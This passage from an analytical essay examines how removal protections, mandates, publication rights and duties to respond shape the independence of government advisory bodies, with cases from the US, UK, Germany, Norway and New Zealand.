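Clear language may not be enough either. Congress had used it for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members a president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump removed two commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces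 them and sues companies. He reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him.

The ruling all but ended *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it created independent agencies. Roberts wrote that all that was left was its observation that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not be subject to the president's removal power, and the court overruled whatever else remained. On 19 October 2026, the court declined to hear a similar case from a former member of the National Labor Relations Board, which ended her attempt to return, as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* explains.

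What remains of *Humphrey's Executor* could matter for advisers. Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates holds executive power, and he cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Such powers may merely help Congress to legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion, but it had five votes. An advisory board that cannot make rules, bring cases or impose penalties seems to have a reasonable claim that it holds no executive power.

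That claim is very uncertain. Roberts's examples of congressional creations without executive power were the Boy Scouts of America, a society of florists and Georgetown University, none of which reviews government programmes. He also confirmed that officials under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, and the privacy board's statute places it in the executive branch. A board that Congress placed in its own branch would have a stronger argument, but it would depend on Congress for money, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. Roberts also argues that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress.

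The privacy board's case is the first real test. The appeals court heard it in November 2026, together with removals at another small board (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The board's original law said that members serve at the president's pleasure. The removed members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from the statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). These changes are better evidence of intent than silence, but the judges who suspended Walton's order wanted express words, and the statute still has none.

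A win would come too late for Felten, whose term ended in January 2025. The law let him stay for at most one more year, which would have run out ten months before the hearing. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028. Even a member with a good case can lose most of a fixed term while the courts decide it.

### Whether a statute protects the body or its members

A statute protects an advisory body much better than it protects the body's members. The drugs council outlasted Nutt, and both ACIP and the privacy board still exist in law. The British AI bodies had no statutory protection and disappeared. When American courts find a removal clause unconstitutional, they usually strike out only that clause, so the agency survives but the president can dismiss its members.

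The most effective protections were requirements that a minister had to meet before taking some other action. A home secretary who wants to ban a drug must first consult the drugs council. A health secretary who wants to change what insurers must cover needs a lawfully appointed ACIP. Removal protection was the least effective, because most of these statutes lacked it and the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's explicit protection. That constitutional obstacle is specific to the US. The British Parliament could limit the grounds on which a minister may dismiss an adviser, but had not done so for the drugs council.

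These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often protections fail. A minister who reads the statute and decides not to dismiss anyone leaves no court record. The cases do show that a body's survival is a poor measure of its independence. After the Office of Technology Assessment closed, nobody could take the lack of warnings from it as reassurance. But when a host replaces a committee's members, the committee keeps its name, its place in other laws and the reputation its earlier members built, so people who don't follow the appointments may go on trusting it.

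## Mandates: what a body must, may and may not examine

A government that cannot dismiss its advisers can still limit what they examine by giving them a narrow mandate. This attracts less attention than a dismissal, because few people notice the absence of a report that the body had no power to write.

The most basic limit is on subject matter. The US privacy board, for example, reviews counterterrorism programmes, so it has no authority over how police use facial recognition against shoplifters. Such a limit does little damage to credibility if the law states it clearly, because readers then know not to take the board's silence on ordinary policing as approval. A vague mandate is worse, because the host can argue after the fact that an awkward inquiry was outside it.

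### Who chooses the questions

A body without own-initiative power can examine only what its host asks it to, so a host that fears the answer to a question can choose not to ask it. A right to publish doesn't help in that case, because there is nothing to publish. The host can also ask a less threatening question, such as whether a product is safe when people follow the instructions, when the real worry is that they don't.

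Own-initiative power can make a body's work less relevant, because members may pursue their own interests while a minister waits for advice on a decision due next month. Most founding laws address this by letting the body choose some topics and the host request others. The body also needs staff and money to use this power.

Swiss law makes part of this power a duty. Article 28 of the *Federal Act of 18 December 1998 on Medically Assisted Reproduction* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1998) requires the national ethics commission to point out gaps in legislation and to advise parliament, the government and the cantons when they ask. Alan Johnson accused David Nutt of campaigning. A minister would find it harder to make that accusation against a Swiss adviser who criticised a law, because parliament has made such criticism part of her job.

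When a body has fixed duties, readers can learn something from its silence, as the worked example of withheld reports showed, but those duties also take up a small body's time. DFØ's *Lov om medisinsk bruk av bioteknologi*, an official evaluation of Norway's first medical biotechnology act, concluded that a duty to comment on individual cases hampered the country's biotechnology advisers in their work on wider ethical and social questions, and it proposed changing the law. It also said it was too early to judge how well the advisers did that wider work, so its conclusion about the duty was a judgement about priorities and not a measured effect.

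### The German Ethics Council and the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board

Germany and Norway each have a standing body that advises on the ethics of biotechnology and can choose its own topics. The German Ethics Council publishes its founding act in English on its website. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (Bioteknologirådet) describes its legal position in its latest annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

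| | German Ethics Council | Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own act, in force since August 2007 | Provisions in the Gene Technology Act and the Biotechnology Act |
| Who chooses the members | The president of the Bundestag (the federal parliament) appoints them, half on parliament's proposal and half on the government's | The government appoints all the members and the chair |
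| Who sets the agenda | The council, though parliament and the government can request opinions | The board, once it has dealt with formal assignments and consultations |
| What it must do | Inform the public, encourage debate, prepare opinions and report every year to parliament and the government | Give opinions on request, inform the public and encourage debate |
| How it records dissent | Members may set out a dissenting view in the opinion itself | In practice, opinions show which members support which recommendation |

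Germany's Deutscher Ethikrat is better protected than its Norwegian counterpart. It has 26 members, who serve four-year terms, renewable once. Serving politicians cannot join, and the government proposes only half the members. Norway's government chooses every member of its board and also has more control over the mandate. *Endringer i genteknologiloven og bioteknologiloven* (2013), a bill from the Norwegian health ministry (Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet), proposed letting the government regulate the board's work under the Gene Technology Act, as it already could under the Biotechnology Act. A mandate is weaker if ministers can adjust it by regulation than if only parliament can amend it.

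Both bodies have nevertheless disagreed with their governments. In spring 2020 the German health minister, Jens Spahn, proposed certificates for people who had become immune to Covid-19, which could have exempted them from some restrictions. After criticism he took the clause out of his bill and asked the council for its view. In September the council advised against introducing certificates for the time being, because nobody knew how long immunity lasted or how well it prevented people from infecting others. The members all agreed on that advice but split in half over whether certificates would be acceptable if the science became clear, and the opinion set out both positions. A single compromise text would have hidden that they disagreed about fairness rather than the evidence.

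That disagreement was fairly mild, since Spahn had already retreated. The Norwegian one went further. A majority of the board had recommended legalising egg donation, but Erna Solberg's government, which had promised the Christian Democrats a veto over changes to the Biotechnology Act, left the proposal out of its bill. In May 2020 three other parties outvoted the government and legalised egg donation. Those parties had their own reasons, so the board deserves little of the credit. But parliament had access to the board's advice, as the host did, and was free to act on it.

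The board also used its own-initiative power in 2018, when it proposed new Norwegian rules on gene editing (Bioteknologirådet 2018) after the EU's highest court had ruled that gene-edited organisms count as genetically modified. In November 2020 the government appointed a committee on gene technology, which published its report, *Genteknologi i en bærekraftig fremtid* (Genteknologiutvalget 2023), in June 2023. The board discussed the report at three meetings. Its reply, Bioteknologirådet's *Høringssvar*, opens with a unanimous recommendation for a legal review of how far Norway can change its law and practice within European rules. It is unclear whether the 2018 proposal led to the committee, but without own-initiative power the board would have had to wait for the government to raise the subject.

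### Findings, recommendations and legal standards

A finding describes the world, including what would probably happen under a given policy. A recommendation is advice on what the government should do, so it also requires a judgement about what matters. Some mandates allow only findings. The UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, has to be "non-prescriptive".

If a body recommends policies, such as a carbon tax or a ban on a drug, critics can dismiss it as political, and they will sometimes be right. A body that reports only findings avoids this criticism, but a minister can welcome its report and do nothing, without contradicting any of it.

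A standard written into law partly solves this problem, because the body can judge policy against it without stating its own preferences. Suppose a statute caps a country's emissions at 300 million tonnes over five years, and the advisory body projects 320 million under current policies. The body can report that the government is set to exceed the cap by 20 million tonnes. That finding is also a verdict, because parliament has already decided how much is too much. The UK's Climate Change Committee assesses progress against legal carbon budgets in the same way.

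Estonia's draft climate law is an example of oversight without such a standard. The Social Democrats wanted binding targets for each sector of the economy and independent oversight, but the governing Reform Party accepted only the oversight. In *Kliimaseaduse peab vastu võtma praegune riigikogu*, an opinion piece from November 2026, Soosaar asks what independent checkers are supposed to check if the law contains no binding targets.

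Canada had pledged to cut emissions to 40–45% below 2005 levels by 2030, but Prime Minister Mark Carney now expects a cut of about a quarter. He plans to track progress with indicators such as the uptake of heat pumps and the amount of power added to the grid. In Global News' *Canada ‘on track’ to cut emissions but won’t reach climate goals*, Rick Smith of the Canadian Climate Institute defends the change, arguing that the indicators are current while emissions figures are a year or two old. Julia Levin of Environmental Defence, a campaign group, replies that the indicators are voluntary, whereas the targets are legally binding, even if missing them has only political consequences. Smith is right that the indicators are more useful for steering policy. But if an indicator has no required level, an adviser can't use it to hold the government to account.

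Numerical standards are limited because governments can change the target or the way they count, and because many questions about new technology have no agreed unit. Norway's Gene Technology Act, for example, requires an assessment of sustainability, benefit to society and ethics before anyone may release a genetically modified organism. Advisers can use this requirement to object that the government skipped a question, but not to measure how far it fell short.

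### How New Zealand narrowed its Climate Change Commission's role

New Zealand's Climate Change Commission has both a legal standard and a duty to advise on policy. Since 2019 the Climate Change Response Act has set emissions targets for 2050 and required the government to keep within five-year emissions budgets. The government must publish a plan for meeting each budget. The commission's *Monitoring report* (2026) describes it as an independent Crown entity. It advises on the targets and budgets and monitors progress. Section 5ZH of the act also requires it to advise the minister on the direction of policy before each plan.

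In November 2025 the government announced that it would end this last duty. It also rejected the commission's advice to strengthen the 2050 target that month, as RNZ (2025) reported. An amending act in December changed the methane part of the target and ended a requirement that settings for the country's emissions trading scheme be consistent with its international climate pledges.

The changes to the commission's role came in a separate bill, which the government introduced on 15 July 2026. According to New Zealand Legislation's *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill*, it would:

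- repeal the commission's function and duty of advising on emissions reduction plans;
- end its duty to consult the public on its advice about emissions budgets;
- cut the maximum number of members, apart from the chair and deputy chair, from seven to five;
- remove the goal of helping to limit warming to 1.5°C from the purposes of emissions budgets.

The climate change minister, Simon Watts, called the existing system "unnecessarily complex and duplicative in parts", The Spinoff reported. The Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* argues that the commission would still give policy advice every five years with its budget recommendations and every year in its monitoring report, and that the minister could still ask it for advice on a plan. On consultation, the ministry argues that experts should inform the commission's advice, while public opinion should inform the government's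 decisions.

The argument about duplication has some force. Under the new timetable the commission would advise on budgets in the third year of each five-year period, and the government would publish its plan in the fifth, so ministers would have some policy advice when they wrote it. But the commission would lose its guaranteed chance to comment on the plan's direction. It could comment only if the minister asked, and a minister who expected criticism would have little reason to ask.

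Critics think that was the purpose. Robert McLachlan, an applied mathematician at Massey University, told the Science Media Centre that the commission had found the government's second plan "wholly inadequate" and seemed to be losing its role because the government didn't like its advice. Barry Barton, a law professor writing for RNZ (2025), argued that the changes ran counter to the act's underlying purpose of making governments accountable for climate policy. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ, which was challenging the second plan in court, argued in *Government considers sidelining Commission* that the advice helps ensure ministers know how to meet binding targets.

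The timing fits McLachlan's explanation but doesn't prove it. The changes came from a wider review of the act, and many of them don't concern the commission. In August 2026 the government also abandoned a plan to review emissions trading settings every two years instead of annually, partly because of feedback from the commission. A government set on ignoring its advisers probably wouldn't have done that.

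Under its narrower mandate, the commission could still assess whether the country was meeting its climate targets. Its monitoring report of July 2026 found that New Zealand was at risk of missing all of them and that current plans would not meet the next emissions budget, according to the Otago Daily Times article *NZ now at risk of missing all climate targets*. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, maintained that the country was "on track for net zero". The act sets the target, so both sides were judging progress against the same number.

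The same report also shows that monitoring can't replace advice given early enough to change a plan. The commission warned that many emissions cuts depend on decisions made well in advance, and that some options had already gone. New forests, for instance, would not grow fast enough to help with the nearest targets. A monitoring report may find a mistake only after the cheapest remedies are no longer available.

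The bill was still before Parliament in August 2026, and an election followed in November. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves, though the next Parliament can revive them. The commission's duty to advise on plans therefore appears to remain in force. NEWS WIRE's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026), an AI-written article based largely on RNZ's reporting, states that the last government had already removed some of the commission's advice requirements, but this may describe the bill as if it had passed.

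New Zealand's outgoing coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to WAM's *New Zealand election results show no parliamentary majority* (2026). It needs the support of the centrist Opportunity party, whose conditions include protecting the commission. National, the largest coalition party, also wants to keep the commission, but its partner ACT wants to abolish it and have a ministry assess progress instead. In late November the parties were about to begin formal talks.

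### Whether advisers should recommend policy

The argument for a narrow scientific mandate is that people who dislike a policy have less reason to doubt the evidence behind it if experts stick to the facts. The argument against is that governments can easily ignore facts presented without recommendations, and that a body that has studied a problem for two years usually knows something about how to fix it.

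Findings alone can be influential when the law or the government has set a standard to compare them with. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, is not allowed to consider the effects of alternative policies. Chancellors still worry about its forecasts because it judges whether they are on course to meet their own fiscal targets. Without a target, the same forecasts would be much easier to ignore.

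A body without a standard needs the power to recommend. It can limit the political risk by making its recommendations conditional on a goal, stating which measures would keep a given danger below a given level and which would not. The government can then openly reject the goal, but it can't easily claim that its existing policy achieves it. Where members disagree about the goal, they can publish their disagreement, as the German council did on immunity certificates.

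The effect of narrowing a mandate also depends on who does it and when. In principle, New Zealand's bill moves the commission closer to the scientific ideal, since the commission would give less policy advice and do more measurement. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Changes announced to the Climate Change Response Act 2002* describes the minister's aim as turning it into a "system monitor". If Parliament had chosen that role in 2019, few people would have seen it as an attack on the commission. When a government proposes it soon after receiving harsh advice, people who thought the commission too political may find its remaining reports more believable. But its members have also learned that an unwelcome recommendation can lead to a narrower mandate.

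## The right to publish

An advisory body with a broad mandate may study an awkward question and still tell nobody outside government what it found. Whether the public hears depends on the body's publication right. People often treat this as one power, but it covers four decisions that different people can hold:

- whether a report comes out at all;
- when it comes out;
- how the authors word it;
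- whether the evidence and any dissents come out with it.

Control over whether a report is published, when, in what words, or how much of it can be enough to weaken it. A minister who cannot suppress an alarming finding may still be able to delay it until after an election, or have "likely" changed to "possible". If only the conclusions are published, outside experts can't check them, and readers have to trust the body.

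### Who usually holds each power

| Arrangement | Whether | When | Wording | Evidence and dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice to a minister | Minister | Minister | Body, though the minister can ask for changes first | Minister |
| Report that a minister must lay before parliament | The law | Minister, within any legal deadline | Body | Varies, and the law is often silent |
| Report that the body publishes and lays itself | The law or the body | Body, or a date in the law | Body | Body |

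Laying a report before parliament means presenting it formally, which puts it on the public record. How well this protects publication depends largely on who lays the report and by when. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, needs the prime minister to check its reports for secrets before it can publish them. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019. He cleared it only after the December general election, and the committee's successor published it in July 2020. The UK's Climate Change Committee is in a stronger position, because it lays its own progress report and the law sets a date of 30 June.

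Laying a report before parliament can also protect the body that wrote it from lawsuits. In the UK, nobody can successfully sue over a paper published by order of either House of Parliament, which would be useful to a body that criticises a named company.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to publish every report it makes under its main duty, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury. The Treasury therefore cannot block publication. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026), the OBR also has complete discretion over the content of its reports. It may ask the Treasury to comment on a draft but doesn't have to.

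The chancellor has more control over timing. She commissions at least two forecasts a year and picks their dates, while the OBR sets the dates of its other publications. In September 2022 this control allowed the then chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, to announce a large package of tax cuts without a forecast. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the OBR had indicated that it was ready to produce one, but Kwarteng did not ask for it. People knew that a forecast normally came with such an announcement, so its absence was itself a bad sign.

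Parliament closed most of this gap in 2024. If a government now announces measures worth at least 1% of GDP that no OBR forecast has covered, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee and publish its own costing, on a date it chooses after consulting the chancellor. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, but the OBR can still do both if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

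A host can still ask for changes even when an advisory body has legal control over its wording. The Independent reported that a Treasury Committee inquiry found a senior minister and Treasury officials had demanded changes that "strayed beyond the factual". The OBR's leaders state in its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) that nobody in government pressed them to change their analysis or conclusions that year. A yearly declaration like this is an easy safeguard, because members who had come under pressure would have to lie or visibly leave the sentence out.

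### The early release of November 2025

The OBR's forecast for the November 2025 Budget contained full details of the chancellor's plans and should have appeared only when Rachel Reeves finished her speech. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), somebody first downloaded the forecast at 11:35, almost an hour before she began speaking. Reuters was reporting its figures by 11:41. By the time Reeves sat down at 13:38, the server had logged 22,347 full downloads.

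A web developer had uploaded the file to what everyone involved thought was a private area of the OBR's website. The BBC (2025) explained that a wrongly configured plug-in made it available to anyone who had the address, which people could guess because it followed the pattern of earlier ones. Somebody's software had been trying the address about once a minute for long stretches since the previous afternoon. The NCSC found no sign of a hostile attack or an inside leak, but it found that outsiders had also opened the March 2025 forecast early.

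The OBR's non-executive directors oversaw an investigation, which reported on 1 December. They called the release the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history and held its leadership responsible, in passages that a Treasury minister read to the Commons (Hansard's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025)). The chair, Richard Hughes, also resigned on 1 December.

Control of publication had made the OBR responsible for computer security, which it was badly equipped to handle. It had no dedicated IT function, yet it ran its website outside the government's network. According to Hansard, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson said in the debate on the resignation that the OBR had apparently done so to ensure its independence from the Treasury. But a body can be independent without its own web server if it has the legal right to decide what goes on the server it uses and somebody competent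 runs that server.

The Treasury published the next forecast, in March 2026, on the OBR's behalf on GOV.UK, the government's main website. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) argued that this should not reduce the OBR's independence and would not give the Treasury any new information. That is probably right, since the Treasury already sees the forecast in advance. Whoever runs the website could still delay a report, but in this case they would be obstructing a legal duty on a publicly known date. By October 2026 the forecast was due to appear on the OBR's own GOV.UK pages (OBR, 2026).

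The episode also raised a suspicion that is hard to settle. Three days before he resigned, Hughes had published a letter to the Treasury Committee about the private forecasts he had given Reeves during the autumn. On 4 November, Reeves had warned publicly that lower productivity would reduce tax receipts. The reduction turned out to be £16 billion, but the letter showed that when she gave the warning she already had a forecast in which other revenue more than made up for it, so that she met her main fiscal rule with £4.2 billion to spare. The opposition accused her of misleading the public. The government replied that welfare decisions costing £6.9 billion would have made her miss the rule by £2.7 billion.

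The shadow chancellor asked for a promise that ministers would not make the OBR a scapegoat. There is no good evidence that Hughes lost his job over the letter. The Treasury had agreed to its release, and the OBR's own directors wrote the critical investigation report that preceded his resignation. If that report had not been published, outsiders would have had trouble telling whether he resigned over a problem with the website or was punished for candour.

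The letter also shows that the OBR's power to publish its evidence is limited. The OBR released the earlier forecasts only with the Treasury's agreement, and its leaders don't intend to do so regularly. The Treasury wants those forecasts to stay private so that ministers can consider options without public speculation, though it acknowledges that the Dutch forecaster publishes a forecast before the budget.

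### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments partial control over wording. Its scientists write a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the assessment as a whole, without negotiating its text. For the summary, government delegates meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through it line by line until they reach consensus on every sentence. The authors can refuse any sentence that the assessment doesn't support, so a government can remove a true sentence much more easily than it can insert a false one.

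The best-known example of governments removing material is the Berlin session to approve the 2014 report on cutting emissions. Governments took out figures that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions had grown. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject had been removed. He wrote that anything that made a single government uncomfortable had to come out, and suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better name for the summary. The full chapter kept the material.

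Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared successive drafts and found, less alarmingly, that the summaries grew longer during approval and that much of the revision had happened in earlier rounds of review. Mach and some of her co-authors had helped to run part of the IPCC's work, so they knew the process well but were not neutral about it. Comparing drafts also can't show what scientists left out from the start because they expected an objection.

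Together, these accounts suggest that approval does most damage where a finding implies that particular countries are to blame. However, governments also find it harder to disown a summary they have agreed to word by word. That benefit may outweigh the damage for broad findings about the climate, especially as the full assessment is public, but it would not for a body whose main job is to report that a particular government or company has failed.

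### SAGE's minutes

When Covid-19 reached the UK, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had no right to publish. It has no founding statute; officials convene it in a crisis, and the Government Office for Science runs its secretariat. Its minutes were usually published after the emergency had ended, a practice better suited to a short emergency, such as a flood, than to a long pandemic. In early 2020, ministers repeatedly said they were following the science, but the public could read little of it and could not find out who most of the scientists were. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in April that officials were withholding members' names on security advice and to protect them from lobbying.

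The government released some papers in March, but pressure to publish more grew in April, when the Guardian reported that the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended SAGE meetings. Nobody outside the group could check whether he had only listened. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, then set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which broadcast its first meeting on 4 May. The government published a list of SAGE's members the same day, released minutes at the end of the month, and published regularly after that.

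These minutes mattered that autumn. On 21 September SAGE advised ministers to consider a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, among other measures. The government published the minutes on 12 October, hours after Johnson announced a milder system of local restrictions. The next day the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker. Johnson resisted until 31 October, when he announced a second national lockdown for England.

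Rising infections probably did more than the minutes to change his mind. But voters learned from the minutes that he had received stronger advice and not taken it, which they could not have found out in March. The minutes came out three weeks late, a long time in a growing epidemic, because the government, not SAGE, controlled the timing.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

American law presumes openness. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups with outside members that advise the president or a federal agency. The vaccine committee injunction rested on the act's rule on balanced membership. A committee under the act must announce its meetings in advance, hold them in public, and let people read its minutes, drafts and working papers. Its charter expires after two years unless the government renews it. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled that a committee should, where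 practicable, make its papers available before or at the meeting that discusses them, without waiting for a freedom of information request.

The act therefore does a lot to get evidence published, but it gives the committee little power. A federal official must approve every meeting and its agenda, and can adjourn a meeting if they think doing so is in the public interest. A host that dislikes a committee's direction can choose not to convene it.

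The act also has several gaps. It exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees and committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and it applies lighter rules to the National Academies. Agencies can close meetings to protect state or trade secrets if they give written reasons. The D.C. Circuit has narrowed the act's reach further. In 2005 it rejected a challenge to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy group because there was no evidence that the industry figures who took part had a vote or a veto. In 2021 it held that a drone committee did not have to release the records of its subgroups, where members often do the detailed work.

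The act requires the president or a delegate to respond to each public report from a presidential advisory committee. Within a year of receiving the report, they must tell Congress what they propose to do about its recommendations, or why they propose no action. This duty does not extend to the many committees that advise agencies, and the act sets no penalty for ignoring it.

### The lawsuit against the National Security Commission on AI

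Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for its records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019.

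The government first argued that the commission was not an agency, so freedom of information law did not apply. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in December 2019 because Congress had set up the commission as an independent establishment in the executive branch. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the 1972 act did not apply. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020 because he found nothing that prevented a body from being both.

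EPIC obtained documents that the commission had not published, including a 2019 presentation comparing China's technology industry with America's. The commission held its first public plenary meeting in July 2020, after it had worked behind closed doors for more than a year and sent Congress an interim report. It later released a draft of its final report and voted on the final version in public in March 2021. The commission closed in October 2021, so the eight months between the lawsuit and the June ruling were a large part of its existence. It is unclear whether openness changed its recommendations, since the ruling did not affect who sat on it.

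In this case, the advisers themselves resisted publication. A right to publish would not have helped EPIC, because an advisory body can choose not to use it. Advisers who share an outlook with their host, or with the industry they study, need a duty to publish as well as a right.

### Whether a body free to publish will be told less

Officials and companies may tell advisers less if they fear it will be published. In the worst case, a body that can publish whatever it likes learns little worth publishing, and the real evidence goes to a more discreet committee.

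The OBR is the best counterexample. Before each Budget the chancellor tells it about tax plans that most of her government hasn't seen, although she knows it will publish a forecast based on them. She has limited choice, because the 2011 act gives the OBR a right to all government information it may reasonably require and lets it demand explanations. The OBR's *Memorandum of understanding* quotes both provisions. The arrangement also protects her, because the OBR publishes nothing about the Budget until she has spoken and leaves out the options she has dropped.

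The accidental release severely tested this arrangement. The Treasury then cut the number of officials who could see the most sensitive Budget information, and the OBR agreed to adopt similar controls. But the OBR kept its legal right of access, and in its annual report it describes its working relationship with the Treasury over the year's two forecasts as largely effective. This is encouraging, but chancellors have an unusual reason to cooperate, because investors are more likely to believe a Budget that comes with an independent forecast.

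The objection is much stronger for AI, because companies may have no legal duty to give an advisory body information. A public body without a legal right to information would worry about being invited back, as the Hugging Face investigators did. It could promise to publish only its own conclusions and keep a company's raw data confidential, but a company that feared the conclusions would still refuse to share the data.

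If a department refuses to share information, the body can at least say so publicly. When the OBR checks the government's estimate of what a policy will cost, it must say whether it agrees, disagrees, or has not had enough time or information to judge. A department can still withhold the figures, but it can't then claim that the OBR has approved them.

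## Duties to respond: from acknowledgement to comply or explain

A minister can let a critical report come out, say nothing about it and wait for people to forget. A duty to respond makes silence unlawful, but laws use the name for obligations of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, a law can require the host to:

1. acknowledge the advice, by confirming that it has arrived;
2. respond by a deadline, by stating a position of some kind on or before a fixed date;
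3. respond with reasons to each recommendation, by stating what it will do about each one and why;
4. comply or explain, by carrying out each recommendation or publishing its reasons for not doing so;
5. follow the advice unless it completes a stated procedure, such as winning a vote in parliament.

A duty to give reasons and a duty to comply or explain can lead to identical documents, but the duties differ when the host does nothing. An inactive host breaches the first by not giving written reasons and the second by not carrying out the recommendation. A reply such as "We will consider this carefully" may also satisfy a duty to give reasons, but it neither complies with the recommendation nor explains why not.

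The strongest duty is rare. In several rounds of US military base closures, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. Once the president approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it, which Congress never did. A body with that much power is close to making the decision itself, so the democratic objection to unelected experts applies to it much more strongly than to an ordinary adviser.

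### What a clause has to settle

A response clause also has to specify who must respond, to whom and by when, whether the response must be public and point by point, and what happens if no response comes. Three laws do this in different ways. The UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* covers one committee and the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) covers one nuclear safety board, while the Dutch Framework Act on Advisory Bodies (Eerste Kamer, *Kaderwet adviescolleges*) sets a general rule for ministers.

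| | UK Climate Change Committee | US nuclear safety board | Dutch advisory bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Secretary of state | Energy secretary | The minister concerned |
| By when | 15 October each year | 45 days after the recommendation's publication | Three months after receipt |
| Who can allow more time | The secretary of state, by an order that Parliament can annul | The board, by up to 45 days | The minister, by giving parliament reasons |
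| To whom | Parliament | The board and the public | Both houses of parliament |
| In public | Yes | Yes, except for classified or otherwise protected information | Yes, through parliament |
| Point by point | "The points raised" in the report | Accept or reject, in whole or part | One position on the advice |
| After silence | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | The minister must explain the delay |

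In Britain the host can postpone its own deadline for responding, but in the United States the secretary has to ask the advisers for an extension.

### The UK Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Committee (CCC) must report every year on the UK's progress towards its five-year carbon budgets and its 2050 target. It must also give its view on what further progress is needed and whether the UK is likely to meet the budgets and the target.

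In the current text of Part 2 of the Climate Change Act 2008, *The Committee on Climate Change*, section 37 requires the government to respond to "the points raised" by the committee. The secretary of state must first consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish authorities on a draft. The final response must reach Parliament by 15 October, three and a half months after the committee's own deadline. The section doesn't require the government to accept or reject any of the points.

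Ministers have used the flexibility over dates. In 2023 they moved the deadline to 31 October. UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) has a printing date of 30 March 2023, more than five months after the usual date for responding to the previous year's report. That delay wasn't necessarily unlawful, because the act sets no limit on how far an order can postpone the response, but it meant the response came three months before the committee's next report.

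The act gives the committee no formal chance to reply to the government's response, so it replies through the press. When the government answered the 2019 report, the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said in a statement that the government had "a plan for a plan" (CCC, 2019). The committee can also check in its next annual report whether the promised policies appeared.

A stronger duty applies to the carbon budgets themselves. If ministers set a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommends, they must publish their reasons. They set the first six budgets in line with its advice, though in 2011 several ministers opposed the level it recommended for the fourth. The government adopted that level only with a promise to review it, and the review left it unchanged in 2014.

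Acceptance of the budgets is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because ministers set them about 12 years ahead, and a minister who agrees to a demanding budget will probably have left office before it starts. Adopting the policies to meet it means spending money and losing votes now, and the committee has often found those policies inadequate. "Comply or explain" may therefore work best on decisions where complying requires the least spending and loses the fewest votes.

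### Evidence that the committee has influence

Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan published two studies in 2021 that covered more than the budgets. For *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, they interviewed people closely involved in British climate policy. Interviewees credited the act with giving policy a clearer long-term direction and improving debate, and saw the committee as central to both. They were less confident that the act could make a reluctant government deliver.

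*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, by the same researchers, combined interviews with an analysis of parliamentary records from roughly the act's first decade to examine when parliamentarians mentioned the committee and how they used its work. Members of all the main parties cited the committee as a trusted source, including to press for stronger policy and to hold ministers to account. The researchers concluded that the committee had materially affected policy, mainly by supplying knowledge that all sides accepted.

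The parliamentary evidence is more persuasive than the interviews because parliamentarians had no reason to please a researcher when they spoke. But it measures only how often politicians used the committee's work, and a politician who quotes a report may have held the same view before reading it. Fankhauser was a member of the committee from its creation until 2016, so he was partly assessing his own work. Neither study can separate the effect of the response duty from that of the committee's expertise, its publication right or the legal targets, because the same act introduced them all.

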